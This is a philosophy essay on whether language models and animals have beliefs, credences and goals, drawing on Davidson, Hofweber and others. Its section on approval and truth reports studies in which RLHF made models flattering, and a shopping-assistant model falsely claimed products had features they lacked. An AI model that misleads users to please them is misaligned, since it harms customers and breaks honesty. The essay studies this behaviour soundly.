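A defender of animal belief could use this method too, because animals also make choices. If a dog prefers a route that is sure to lead to food over one that might lead to better food, we can infer something about what it expects and wants. But such choices would not distinguish between beliefs that differ only slightly in content. We can draw much finer distinctions with a speaker, because we can also observe which sentences they accept as true and in which circumstances. Still, the fact that we can describe a creature's beliefs only roughly does not show that it has none.

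### What typed answers leave out

Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004) reprints his two essays on computers. "Turing's Test" is about a test that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator types questions to a person and a computer, both out of sight, and tries to tell from their typed answers which is the person. Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would have at least a 30 per cent chance of fooling an average interrogator in a five-minute interview.

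Davidson thought that Turing was probably right about this, but asked whether success would show that the computer thinks. Since a computer might think and still be easy to distinguish from a person, he changed the test so that the interrogator questions a single object and has to decide whether it is thinking.

Suppose the object produces grammatical English, and its answers fit the questions and one another. Davidson agrees that this could not be an accident. The answers must come from knowledge of English and of the world, but that knowledge might belong to a programmer. The programmer could have given the object rules that connect words only with other words, so that it answers "Paris", for example, whenever someone asks for the capital of France. The answer would have a meaning because the programmer had given it one, but the object would not mean anything by it.

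Davidson describes this as a difference between syntax, which covers the form of sentences and the rules for combining words, and semantics, which covers the relations between words and the world, such as reference and truth. The typed answers are evidence that the object has the syntax of English. To find out whether it uses "dog" to refer to dogs, the interrogator has to know what causes it to use the word, and the screen hides this. Davidson objects that the test provides too little outward evidence, not that it relies on such evidence.

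Davidson would let the interrogator watch the object interact with the world. If a dog walks past and the object says "That's a dog", the interrogator can see both the dog and the response, and can check what happens when a cat walks past instead. The object must therefore be able to perceive many of the things the interrogator perceives. It does not need human sense organs, since blind people can perceive the same things as sighted people. Davidson adds that it makes most sense to treat thoughtfulness as a matter of degree, as it is in a growing child. In "Rational Animals" he had emphasised the sharp difference between having propositional attitudes and having none, though he allowed borderline cases there too.

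Davidson holds that saying the right word at the right moment is still not enough. An engineer could give a computer a camera and a program that makes it say "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range. We can normally assume that a person acquired this habit through past experience of dogs, but we cannot assume this about a computer. His reason is the same as in the water and twater case. If a speaker had only met "cogs", which look exactly like dogs, his word "dog" would apply to cogs, even if he used it of a real dog.

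In "Representation and Interpretation", Davidson takes this requirement to an extreme. He imagines lightning striking a rotten log in a swamp and by chance producing an exact physical copy of him. The copy greets his friends and seems to answer questions in English. Davidson denies that it has thoughts, because it has never met his friends or learned any words. He does not object to its strange origin or to what it is made of. He writes that he would not change his mind about the philosopher Daniel Dennett's mental powers if Dennett turned out to be made of silicon chips.

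The history requirement is the hardest of Davidson's conditions to accept. An interpreter who met the swamp copy would easily understand it and explain its behavior by attributing Davidson's beliefs to it. Davidson can reply that the interpreter has made a natural mistake about the copy's past, like someone who takes a cog for a dog. He also says it is unclear exactly what kind of history each kind of thought requires.

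### What a program represents and what it believes

In "Representation and Interpretation", Davidson also says he thinks we speak metaphorically when we say that a computer plays chess. A player has to want to win, or at least understand what winning is, and not only in chess. This requires some grasp of rules and games. The player also needs other desires, since an ordinary desire competes with others and weakens after repeated frustration.

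Davidson makes the same point about belief with an airline timetable. We can learn from a computer that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30 a.m. But Davidson denies that the computer knows this, because it does not know what a flight is, where Turin is, or that Tuesday is a day of the week. One could add these facts to its memory, and in principle everything else a person knows about flights. Until the computer contains much of the basic information that people have, Davidson will say that it represents the departure time, but not that it believes anything about that time.

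On this view, an ordinary chess program can represent the danger to the white queen without believing that the queen is in danger, because the program has no concept of a game and no desires. The sentence "The chess program believes that the white queen is in danger" is therefore false if taken literally.

Even if the machine had beliefs, reading its program would not show what they were. A program is a set of formal rules that do not specify what their symbols stand for. The designer may use a symbol to represent the queen, but that does not mean it represents the queen for the machine. Davidson also imagines a builder who copies a person molecule by molecule. The builder could know everything about the copy's physics and biology and still have no idea what it thinks.

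He illustrates the gap with a man who counts sheep to fall asleep. Some goats get into the line, and the man is too drowsy to remember the words "sheep" and "goat". He can still list the goats as animals 3, 9, 10 and 11. But the list does not help him state a general truth about goats, such as that they have horns. Similarly, every mental event may have a physical description even if physical vocabulary provides no general way to pick out beliefs.

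An interpreter has to use standards of reasonableness to identify someone's beliefs. Someone who believes that Honolulu is west of Tahiti ought to believe that Tahiti is east of Honolulu. If a remark of theirs seems to show that they also think Tahiti is west of Honolulu, we have probably misunderstood it. A physicist also uses standards to choose between theories, but does not have to find quarks reasonable. Davidson thinks that an interpreter must find a believer largely reasonable, and that this makes explanations that cite beliefs different in kind from those that cite a program.

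### The conditions and the form of the sentence

None of these conditions follows from Davidson's analysis of belief sentences. On Lepore and Loewer's version, the sentence about the dog is true as long as the dog has a belief state that matches the speaker's utterance of "The cat went up that oak tree". The dog does not need the concept of belief or any particular history, so someone can accept the analysis and hold that the sentence is true of Malcolm's dog. The same goes for other relational analyses. If the that-clause refers to a proposition, we still have to ask what relates a dog or a computer to it.

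One can also accept the conditions without the analysis. Take a philosopher who agrees with Hofweber that that-clauses do not refer and who thinks that only creatures with language have beliefs. With the internal reading of "everything", this philosopher could write:

⋀p (x believes that p → x has language)

One instance is "If the dog believes that the cat went up that oak tree, the dog has language". No part of this sentence refers to an utterance or a proposition.

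Both of Davidson's projects start from a person who uses their own sentences to make sense of someone else. But his treatment of reports weakens one of his arguments about the dog. He holds that two reports that differ in meaning can be equally correct, as with the man and his refrigerator. If so, our difficulty in choosing between two reports of the dog's belief does not show that the dog has no belief. Davidson could reply that each report about the man belongs to an interpretation of a great deal of speech and behaviour, while the dog's much simpler behaviour gives us less reason to use such an elaborate scheme at all. This reply depends on his view of what believers are like, not on the logical form of the report.

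### Libraries, librarians and interpretationism

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, start from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have already written. They call their version of this view bibliotechnism, and add to it the claim that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

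If bibliotechnism is true, any meaning in a model's text must come from the text that people wrote. This is easy to accept for a photocopier. A copy of "Shakespeare was born in 1564" is about Shakespeare because the original was, even if nobody meant to copy it. Language models also produce new sentences, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that these can inherit their meaning too. The words come from the training text, and the model combines them into intelligible sentences because the sentences in that text were intelligible, whereas a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. Their account is close to what Davidson says about the programmer who gives a computer's words their meaning.

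New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and state true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from the training text if nobody there used it for him. On a standard theory, a person introduces a new name by intending to use it for something. If models have intentions, the same theory explains how "Marion Starlight" could refer to Robespierre.

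Defenders of bibliotechnism could instead look for the intention in a human being, such as the model's designer, the prompt's author or the reader. Lederman and Mahowald find problems with each proposal. They object, for example, that a text does not get its meaning just because readers can learn something from it. People could learn about the weather from a frog that croaks a sound like "rain" only on nights before it rains, but the frog would not be using the English word. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that new names are some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions, though they also have some sympathy for the reply that the new names do not really refer. Davidson could make that reply, because all the evidence in the example is typed text.

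Lederman and Mahowald connect the problem with interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if we can explain its behaviour well by supposing that it has them. They judge an explanation by how accurate its predictions are, how many different situations it covers, and how easily people can derive predictions from it. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground does not help us predict when apples will fall. Saying that a friend wants coffee helps us predict what the friend will do, and it is far easier to use than a description of the friend's atoms.

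The same standards may support ascribing beliefs to language models. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may then generate sentences about Lu teaching students and reading French. A full explanation of this output would have to include the model's training and an enormous number of internal weights. It is much easier to explain the output by ascribing to the model the belief that Lu is a professor of French history, along with general beliefs about such professors. If the model gave wildly inconsistent answers about everything, this simpler explanation would fail, and interpretationists would say that the model had no beliefs. They can accept some inconsistency, since people are inconsistent too.

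Lederman and Mahowald name Davidson as an interpretationist, but his position in "Rational Animals" does not fit their definition. He accepts that we can explain a dog's behaviour well by assigning it beliefs, but denies that the dog has any. His essays on computers add requirements about history and contact with a shared world. An interpretationist who drops these requirements can much more easily ascribe beliefs to language models. Lederman and Mahowald stress that such beliefs would not require consciousness.

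Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, put more weight on action. They argue that language models have internal representations of the world. But beliefs and desires should also give a system stable dispositions to act, and they leave open whether models have these. They find some evidence of such dispositions in how models play simple strategic games, but consider it inconclusive.

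Chalmers has introduced the term "quasi-belief", which lets people describe what a system does even if they disagree about whether it has real beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes that p. A language model can therefore have quasi-beliefs whether or not it has beliefs. Davidson could use the term for Malcolm's dog, since he thinks we can explain its behaviour by assigning it beliefs it does not have.

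### Models with tools, images and long interactions

Davidson died in 2003, before today's language models existed, so applying his conditions to them extends his view. These models are in some ways the reverse of Malcolm's dog, which perceives trees and cats and has a long history with them but has no language. A language model answers questions, corrects people, and can write that its own earlier answer was wrong. If a person did these things, we would have excellent evidence that they had the concept of a false belief. But the model does them by typing answers, which Davidson would not accept as sufficient evidence about a machine.

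A model that uses tools provides another kind of evidence. Suppose it writes a program, predicts that the program will pass a test, runs it and gets an error message. It then changes the program and runs the test again. The error message was not in the model's human-written training text, and an interpreter can see the same message and observe what the model does next. The model and the interpreter therefore seem to respond to a shared world, at least of files and programs. The model's behaviour resembles Arthur's with the metal and raises the same dispute about whether it recognised that its prediction was false or just produced different output in response to different input.

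With images, an interpreter can also test how a model uses words for ordinary things, by showing it photographs of dogs, wolves and toy dogs and seeing which it calls "dog". This supplies some of what Turing's test left out, but Davidson would still ask how the model came to use the word correctly. The model learned to recognise dogs from images, many of which real dogs helped to cause, and not from a rule that someone wrote. In this respect it is more like a person who has learned about an animal from books and films than like Davidson's computer with a camera.

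Davidson requires a machine to have learned from causal interactions with the world, and it is uncertain whether training on images and text counts. He says that you do not know a person you have never seen, talked to or corresponded with, which suggests that exchanging letters can be enough contact for some kinds of knowledge. But a person who writes letters has also encountered many other people and things. A model trained only on records has no such experience to build on, while one that controls a robot or repeatedly tests its own programs has at least some.

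Long interactions also raise the question of whether the history belongs to the model's weights or to the whole system. In many systems, the weights stay the same during a conversation, and earlier parts affect later answers only because the system supplies them again as text. In such a system, a month of conversation with Anna leaves the weights unchanged but is part of the history of the whole system, which includes the stored text. An interpreter who wants to say what the model believes about Anna has to decide which of the two "the model" refers to.

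Davidson's objection to the airline computer applies less strongly to these models. They can answer detailed questions about flights, Turin and the days of the week, and can use the answers to plan a journey. If their training gives their words meaning, they may have the large body of connected information he requires. It is harder to tell whether they meet his condition about desire. A model can pursue a task through many steps, but that does not show that it wants to finish the task in the way a chess player wants to win. The chess player also has other desires, which might lead the player to give up the game.

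## Hofweber's argument about belief in language models

Davidson's swamp copy lacks beliefs because it has the wrong history. Hofweber also thinks that history helps decide whether a system has beliefs, but the history that matters to him is how developers trained it. He and three computer scientists present this view in *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024), where they ask whether standards of rationality apply to language models. One such standard is that nobody should hold contradictory beliefs. A toaster can't violate this standard because it has no beliefs, so they first have to ask whether language models have any.

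### From information to belief

There is a quick argument that language models have beliefs. Many models can name the capital of France, so they know that Paris is the capital of France. Almost all philosophers agree that knowing something involves believing it, so the models must believe it too.

Hofweber and colleagues think this is too quick. We can learn about words from a dictionary, and about local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. Similarly, a model might know nothing itself and still carry information that people can use.

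Hofweber and colleagues grant that a language model's internal states represent the world, which many critics doubt, and ask whether any of these representations are beliefs. People also have representations that are not beliefs, such as imaginings. If someone falsely imagines being the head chef at a French restaurant, nothing is wrong with the imagining, but if they believe it, the belief is defective. It may give them confidence in the kitchen, but it still fails to do what a belief is supposed to do. Hofweber and colleagues describe truth as the standard of correctness for belief.

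In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of texts. Hofweber and colleagues argue that the standard for each of the model's internal states is therefore whether it improves those predictions. If most of the texts say that bulls hate red, a state that represents bulls as hating red may meet this standard by helping the model predict those texts, even though bulls do not hate red. The same applies if the model builds up a detailed picture of the world, since a false but simpler picture might sometimes help it predict the texts better. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model with only ordinary pre-training has no beliefs.

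The models most people use have had further training, called fine-tuning. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and a second model learns to predict the ratings. Developers then adjust the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Raters can reward many qualities, including brevity, helpfulness and truth. If they reward truth, the training favours internal states that help the model give true answers. On this argument, those states gain a new function, truth becomes part of their standard of correctness, and they can become beliefs.

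The argument works only if fine-tuning changes the model itself. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) supports this premise by explaining that RLHF changes the same weights that encode the model's knowledge, rather than adding a removable filter to an unchanged core.

Hofweber and colleagues suggest two other ways a model's states could acquire the standard of truth. Developers could connect the model to a camera, so that its states respond to what is in front of it. They could also choose training texts because they are true. Texts that were mostly true by luck would not be enough, because the standard depends on what the states are supposed to do.

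On this view, "The language model believes that Paris is the capital of France" can be false of a model before fine-tuning and true afterwards, even if the model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" both times.

### Degrees of belief from "yes" and "no"

People believe some things more strongly than others. Philosophers call the strength of a belief a credence and measure it from 0 to 1. Language models also work with numbers between 0 and 1, but these are probabilities of tokens. Hofweber and colleagues connect credences to token probabilities with a proposal they call the Minimal Assent Connection. Roughly, a model's credence in p depends on how likely it is to answer "yes" to the question "Is it the case that p?"

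"Yes" is not the only way to agree, so they add up the probabilities of all replies that assent, such as "yes", "sure" and "indeed". They call the total as(p). The total for replies that dissent, such as "no" and "never", is ds(p). The model may also avoid the question, for example by refusing to discuss the topic. To stop such replies from lowering the credence, they compare assent only with dissent:

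cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

The following probabilities are invented. Let p be "Paris is the capital of France" and not-p be "Paris is not the capital of France".

| Reply | Asked about p | Asked about not-p |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Other assent | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| "No" | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Other dissent | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Anything else | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The credences are:

cr(p) = 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.9
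cr(not-p) = 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.48) = 0.2

A researcher who cannot list every form of assent and dissent can instead count just "yes" and "no". Here this shortcut gives the same results, 0.63/0.70 and 0.10/0.50, but with other numbers it could be less accurate.

The two credences add up to 1.1, although the probabilities of a sentence and its negation should add up to 1. The definition allows this because the credences come from answers to two separate questions. They would add up to 1 if the model assented to each sentence exactly as strongly as it dissented from the other. In the example, it dissents from p with probability 0.08 but assents to not-p with probability 0.12. Hofweber and colleagues treat a sum of 1 as a requirement of rationality and leave it out of the definition. If the definition guaranteed it, nobody could use the credences to test whether a model meets the requirement.

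The requirement itself rests on an argument by the philosopher James Joyce. It measures a believer's inaccuracy with the Brier score. To calculate the score, we give each true sentence the value 1 and each false sentence the value 0, subtract the credence from that value, square the result and add up the squares. A lower score is better. We can compare the model's credences with a pair that adds up to 1:

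| Credences in p and not-p | Score if p is true | Score if p is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.20 | 0.050 | 1.450 |
| 0.85 and 0.15 | 0.045 | 1.445 |

The second pair is more accurate whether or not Paris is the capital of France. Joyce proved that whenever credences break the rules of probability, some credences that obey them are more accurate in every possible case. This gives a believer a reason to obey the rules only if it aims at truth. Hofweber and colleagues therefore apply the requirement to models fine-tuned for truthfulness, but not to models with only pre-training, whose texts contradict one another.

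The formula gives a number for any model that assigns some probability to assent or dissent, including a pre-trained model that, according to Hofweber and colleagues, has no beliefs. So the number measures strength of belief only if we have another reason to think the model has beliefs. The method also relies on the model's answers, so it fails if the model lies. Hofweber and colleagues accept this limit and say they measure "revealed" belief.

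Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report a more general objection from Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, who think there is no reliable way to derive credences in propositions from the probabilities of tokens. For example, a model might be more likely to say "yes" to "Is it the case that Paris is the capital of France?" than to "Is it the case that France has Paris as its capital?" If both questions concern the same proposition, the formula gives the model two different credences in it.

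### Changing one fact in a model

Suppose a fine-tuned model says in one conversation that Paris is the capital of France and in another that it is not. The model may be irrational, or it may be reproducing contradictions in its training texts, as pre-training taught it to do. Hofweber and colleagues point out that we cannot easily tell which is true of today's models, because nobody controls their large training sets for consistency.

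The same four researchers and Xiang Zhou therefore trained a model on text they had generated themselves. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024), they used the model to study model editing, in which researchers adjust a trained model's weights to change its answer to a particular question. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) had already examined whether changing one of a model's beliefs also changes the beliefs that follow from it.

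Hase and colleagues took names and facts from Wikidata, a public database, and turned them into simple sentences about an imaginary world. Some facts in this world make others more likely. For example, where someone studied affects their probable occupation. The text contained 100,000 facts and 204 million tokens, including some deliberate errors. For each fact, the model read ten basic sentences, at least six of which were correct. The model was small, with 83 million parameters (adjustable numbers), but it learned more than 90 per cent of the facts.

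The researchers compared the language model with a Bayesian model, a statistical program that counted the evidence in the same text and updated its probabilities by the rules of probability. In one test, they changed where a woman called Grace Stone Coates had studied to San Salvador University. In the imaginary world, this made "politician" her most likely occupation, instead of "Hollywood producer". The language model learned the new university, but its prediction of her occupation did not change. It also failed to accept a sentence saying the new claim about her university "is true".

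They ran 5,000 tests. These are the results for the edits that should have changed a second fact about the same person or thing, as the share of the language model's answers that agreed with the Bayesian model:

| Fact | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The second fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
| The first kind of fact about another subject | 91% | 90% |
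| The second kind of fact about another subject | 98% | 98% |

In the tests where agreement fell from 97 to 1 per cent, the right answer about the second fact had changed, and the language model presumably kept its old one, as it did with Coates's occupation. The fall therefore does not show that the edit destroyed what the model had learned about that fact. Across all 5,000 tests, including those in which the second answer should have stayed the same, agreement on the second fact fell from 93 to 76 per cent.

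Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better, but they also explain why this kind of editing might fail in any model. It trains the model a little more on a single sentence, and neither pre-training nor RLHF has taught the model to work out what else should change when it is given a new fact. Sometimes even people can't say what should change. If we told a model that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, it would be unclear whether the model should make both men American, both Canadian, or both some other nationality.

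The small model in the experiment was only pre-trained, on text with deliberate errors, so on Hofweber's own argument it had no beliefs and no obligation to be coherent. Its failure shows that the editing method does not produce the results of rational belief revision, but not that a model with beliefs is irrational. Hofweber and colleagues also report that the model's probabilities seemed to follow the degree of incoherence in its training text, and they take this as evidence that rational standards have an effect. But a model that only learns to match its training text should show the same pattern.

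In 2025, Slocum and colleagues had more success with larger models by training them on generated documents. These models applied an implanted claim to new tasks much more reliably than directly edited models did. The documents may have spelled out some of these applications, so the results do not show that the models worked out the consequences for themselves. The training also did not always make a model coherent, since one model used a false law of gravity and also called it false.

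### Approval and truth

Hofweber and colleagues raise the objection to their own argument that raters reward answers they believe to be true, rather than comparing answers with the facts directly. They leave this objection open and note that a similar question arises about people, since perception may show us only how things appear.

The objection is weak if raters are trying to reward true answers. They will sometimes reward a false one, but they will regard that as a mistake when they learn the facts. They are therefore applying a standard of truth, though imperfectly. Similarly, we do not conclude that students lack beliefs just because their teachers make errors.

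The problem is more serious if raters reward answers because they like them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises research by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters tended to prefer answers that matched a user's views. Training a model to satisfy these preferences sometimes made it less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering.

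Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied what happens when training rewards a user's immediate satisfaction. In their test, a model worked as a shopping assistant and helped a customer who wanted a product with a certain feature. The researchers controlled what the model knew about the cheapest product. It might know that the product had the feature, know that it lacked it, or have no information. They then recorded how often the model claimed that the product had the feature. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta:

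| What the model knew | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed it after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model believed from the probability of the first token of its answer to a multiple-choice question. This method is close to counting only "yes" and "no" under the Minimal Assent Connection. They concluded that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth about the products, rather than confused about them.

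These results conflict with the claim, in the conclusion of *Are Language Models Rational?*, that models trained with RLHF are fine-tuned for truthfulness. What RLHF rewards depends on the raters and their instructions. The shopping assistant learned to please customers, and on Hofweber's argument this training gave its states the function of pleasing customers. Any beliefs it had about the products must have come from some other part of its training. The main argument still holds, but it applies to fewer models than the conclusion suggests, and we can't tell which ones just from knowing that a developer used RLHF.

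Some training rewards correctness more directly. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, distinguishes rewards based on a rater's approval from rewards based on an independent check, such as running a program's tests or verifying a proof. Reynolds describes a flattering model as one that accurately tracks the wrong target. There is a stronger case for applying the standard of truth to a model rewarded for correct proofs, at least in mathematics. But independent checks cover only some subjects, and tests can be incomplete. It is unclear whether training on proofs would also make the standard of truth apply to a state that represents Paris as the capital of France. The same question arises about training on approval, since raters see answers on only a small share of the subjects a model has learned about.

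### Whether training can set a standard at all

Hofweber's argument assumes that selection can give an internal state a function. Many philosophers make a similar assumption to explain how a state can misrepresent something. Millière and Buckner use the example of a frog with a neural state that usually occurs in response to flies but sometimes to bees. If the state represented whatever causes it, it would represent "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. If evolution selected it for detecting flies, we can say that it misrepresents a bee as a fly. Training also selects some states over others, so it might give a language model's states such functions.

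Philosophers who accept this disagree about which kind of training is enough. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) describes Patrick Butlin's doubt that predicting words could connect a model's outputs with the world, since the task concerns only language. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière reply that fine-tuning on human preferences can make the connection, because it can favour factually accurate answers. Their argument resembles Hofweber's but concerns an earlier question, whether a model's states represent the world at all. Hofweber and colleagues grant that they do. If fine-tuning is what makes them represent the world, a model with only pre-training lacks beliefs because its states don't represent the world, which is a simpler reason than Hofweber's.

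A comparison with evolution creates a difficulty for Hofweber's claim about pre-training. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet people track the truth in many areas because doing so was useful. This is their reply to critics who say that a model knows nothing because it only predicts text. Hofweber can accept this, since he allows that a pre-trained model may represent the world accurately. But he also says that the states of such a model have the job of predicting text, and that truth is at best a means to this. By the same reasoning, human beliefs would have the job of helping people reproduce, and a false belief that led to more children would not be defective.

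If we say instead that human beliefs have truth as their standard because they usually helped our ancestors by being true, we can say something similar about some pre-trained models. Millière and Buckner describe Othello-GPT, a model trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello, which developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers changed its representation of a square, its predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. The representation helps the model predict moves by being true of the board, so truth looks like part of what the representation is for. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that human beliefs get their standard from something other than evolution, but they do not say what, and they admit that it is unclear exactly what gives a state truth as its standard.

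An interpretationist, who holds that a system has beliefs if we can explain its behaviour well by assigning them, needs no such standard. If two models had exactly the same weights, one through fine-tuning for truthfulness and the other by accident, they would behave alike, so an interpretationist would ascribe the same beliefs to both. Hofweber's argument gives a reason to ascribe beliefs only to the first. An interpretationist would also treat severe incoherence as a reason to deny that a model has beliefs, whereas Hofweber allows that a model fine-tuned for truthfulness can have badly incoherent beliefs and be irrational.

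### Credences and that-clauses

Hofweber's view of which language models have beliefs is independent of his view of what belief sentences mean. *Are Language Models Rational?* does not discuss that-clauses or quantifiers, and its argument about truth would work equally well if that-clauses referred to propositions or if Davidson's analysis of belief sentences were correct. Someone could also agree with Hofweber that these clauses do not refer and still hold that no language model has beliefs.

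The paper defines a credence function as one that assigns numbers to propositions, and a function normally takes objects as its inputs. If that-clauses do not refer to such objects, Hofweber needs another way to understand the definition. He could treat it as a pattern with one instance for each English sentence, such as "The model's credence that Paris is the capital of France is 0.9". This reading, which the paper does not give, fits the Minimal Assent Connection, because a researcher has to put a sentence into the question "Is it the case that …?" On this reading, if a model believed something that no English sentence expresses, the method would assign no credence to that belief, because nobody could ask the model about it in English.

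## Sentences that attribute goals

Besides asking what a system believes, people ask what it is trying to achieve, and they usually answer without a that-clause:

- The chess program wants to win.
- The chess program is looking for a flaw in Black's defence.
- The chess program's goal is to raise the score.

Here "wants" takes an infinitive and "is looking for" takes a noun phrase. "The chess program's goal is to raise the score" resembles an identity statement, with a phrase on each side of "is". None of these sentences contains a smaller sentence that could be true or false on its own. Davidson and Hofweber designed their analyses for that-clauses, which do contain one, so each analysis needs additions to cover goals. The additions below go beyond what either wrote about that-clauses.

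### The missing subject of "to win"

On Davidson's analysis, a speaker reports an attitude by making an utterance that matches it in content. Someone who says only "to win" has not said who wins, so Davidson would have to supply the missing words:

The chess program wants that. It wins.

Both the "that" and the subject of "wins" are now unspoken. The result also blurs the difference between wanting to win and wanting a particular player to win, when that player is in fact oneself. Suppose Anna enters the program in an online tournament under the name Rook7, and the program reads the standings without registering that it is Rook7. It might want Rook7 to lose the next game, because Rook7 leads the table, and still want to win its own. Just as "She is hungry" can samesay "I am hungry", "It wins" would match both the program's desire to win and a desire that Rook7 win. Davidson would need a stricter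 kind of match to tell these desires apart.

Shared goals raise a related problem. If Anna is playing against the program, we can say that they want the same thing, to win, although at most one of them can get it. The shared thing can't be the proposition that Anna wins, because the program doesn't want that. A relational analyst could say instead that each wants to have the same property, that of winning. Hofweber can let infinitives fill the gap in his disjunction:

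(Anna wants to win ∧ the program wants to win) ∨ (Anna wants to draw ∧ the program wants to draw) ∨ …

He still has to explain how "to win" gets its subject from "Anna" in one place and from "the program" in another.

### Looking for a proof that does not exist

Suppose a mathematics program is looking for a proof of a statement that is false, though nobody knows it. "The program has found a proof" can't be true, because there is no proof to find. "The program is looking for a proof" can still be true, so this sentence does not relate the program to a proof.

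In his 1956 article, Quine treated hunting lions as striving to find one. If Davidson borrowed this paraphrase, he could write:

The program is striving for that. It finds a proof.

"A proof" now belongs to an utterance outside the claim about the program, so the claim does not imply that a proof exists. But the paraphrase adds the verb "finds", which the original speaker never used. Hofweber needs no paraphrase, because he holds that "a proof" can specify what the program is looking for even though it doesn't refer to anything.

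Some searches do concern a particular object. If Anna has planted one flaw in Black's defence and asked the program to find it, there is a flaw that the program is looking for. If she has only asked whether the defence has any flaws, the program is not looking for any particular flaw, even if the defence has several. Hofweber would use an ordinary quantifier over flaws in the first case and leave "a flaw" inside the description of the search in the second.

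He could treat "The program's goal is to raise the score" as he treats "The number of bagels I had is two". The sentence would then rearrange "The program aims to raise the score" to stress the aim, rather than state an identity between two objects. But we also use "goal" without attributing a desire to the thing that has the goal. "The goal of this exercise is to control the centre" describes what a teacher wants, since an exercise has no desires. A statement about a program's goal may likewise describe only what its programmers built it to do. Davidson allows for this when he accepts that a computer system can represent ends that we cannot interpret it as having.

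### "There is something it wants"

On the internal reading, this sentence is equivalent to a disjunction that includes infinitives and noun phrases:

The program wants to win ∨ the program wants a draw ∨ the program wants Black to resign ∨ …

The disjunction is true if at least one of its disjuncts is true, and none of the disjuncts refers to a goal. On the external reading, there has to be an object that the program wants, but this object could be a proposition or a possible outcome of the game, neither of which is inside the computer.

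So the sentence can be true on either reading even if the program's memory contains nothing that an engineer could identify as its goal. A program that learned chess by playing against itself might contain only numbers that turn positions into moves. If wanting to win consists in reliably choosing moves that lead to a win, that program may want to win. But a file headed "Goals" containing the line "Win the game" is no evidence of a desire if no part of the program ever reads it.

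Trueman's higher-order quantifier cannot cover both infinitives and noun phrases at once. This is a problem because someone who remembers only that the program wanted either a draw or to castle can say "There is something it wants" without making a pun. Trueman could reply that wanting a draw is wanting to get a draw, which would turn the noun phrases into infinitives. Without such a reduction, the example favours Hofweber's disjunction, or a relational analysis that puts everything a system can want into one domain.

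### Working out desires, beliefs and meanings together

The same choice can result from different beliefs and desires. To separate them, Ramsey starts with a proposition the person considers as likely as its negation. Suppose Anna would rather win a horse than five dollars. If she doesn't care whether she gets the horse on heads and the money on tails, or the reverse, she must think heads and tails equally likely. Her choices among further bets on the coin then show how much more she values some outcomes than others, and from these values one can calculate how strongly she believes other propositions.

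Davidson objects in "A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action" (1980) that this method assumes the subject understands the words describing the wagers in the same way as the experimenter. But we usually find out what people mean partly by finding out what they believe and want. Davidson therefore looks for evidence that someone could collect before knowing what the speaker means, believes or wants. He chooses the attitude of preferring one sentence true rather than another. An observer can know that a speaker has this attitude to two sentences without understanding either of them. The attitude relates the speaker to the sentences themselves, so it holds however we describe them, and substitution failure does not arise.

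Davidson then adapts a version of decision theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which does without wagers. It gives each sentence a probability and a desirability. A sentence that is bound to be true, such as "White wins or White does not win", has a desirability of 0, because its truth makes no difference to anyone. A sentence s and its negation must therefore balance:

prob(s) × des(s) + prob(not-s) × des(not-s) = 0

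The two probabilities add up to 1, so we can solve for the probability of s:

prob(s) = 1 / (1 − des(s)/des(not-s))

For example, if "White wins" has a desirability of 4 for a player and its negation has −1, the player gives "White wins" a probability of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2.

To use this formula, the observer has to know which sentence is the negation of which. Davidson shows that preferences can reveal this too. A sentence and its negation can't both be better, or both be worse, than a sentence that is bound to be true. He derives from this principle a pattern of preferences that an unknown connective can fit only if it means "not both". Logicians can define "not", "and" and "or" from "not both", so the observer can assign probabilities and desirabilities to all the speaker's sentences. The observer still has to find out what the sentences are about by noticing what changes the speaker's confidence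 in them. If confidence in "The coffee is ready" rises when the coffee is ready and falls when it is not, that is a reason to take the sentence to mean that the coffee is ready.

Davidson offers this as a proof that someone could work out desires, beliefs and meanings together, not as a description of how people understand one another. The method requires an agent whose preferences among sentences are largely consistent. Malcolm's dog has no sentences, so we cannot use it to find out what the dog wants.

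### Two scales, one set of preferences

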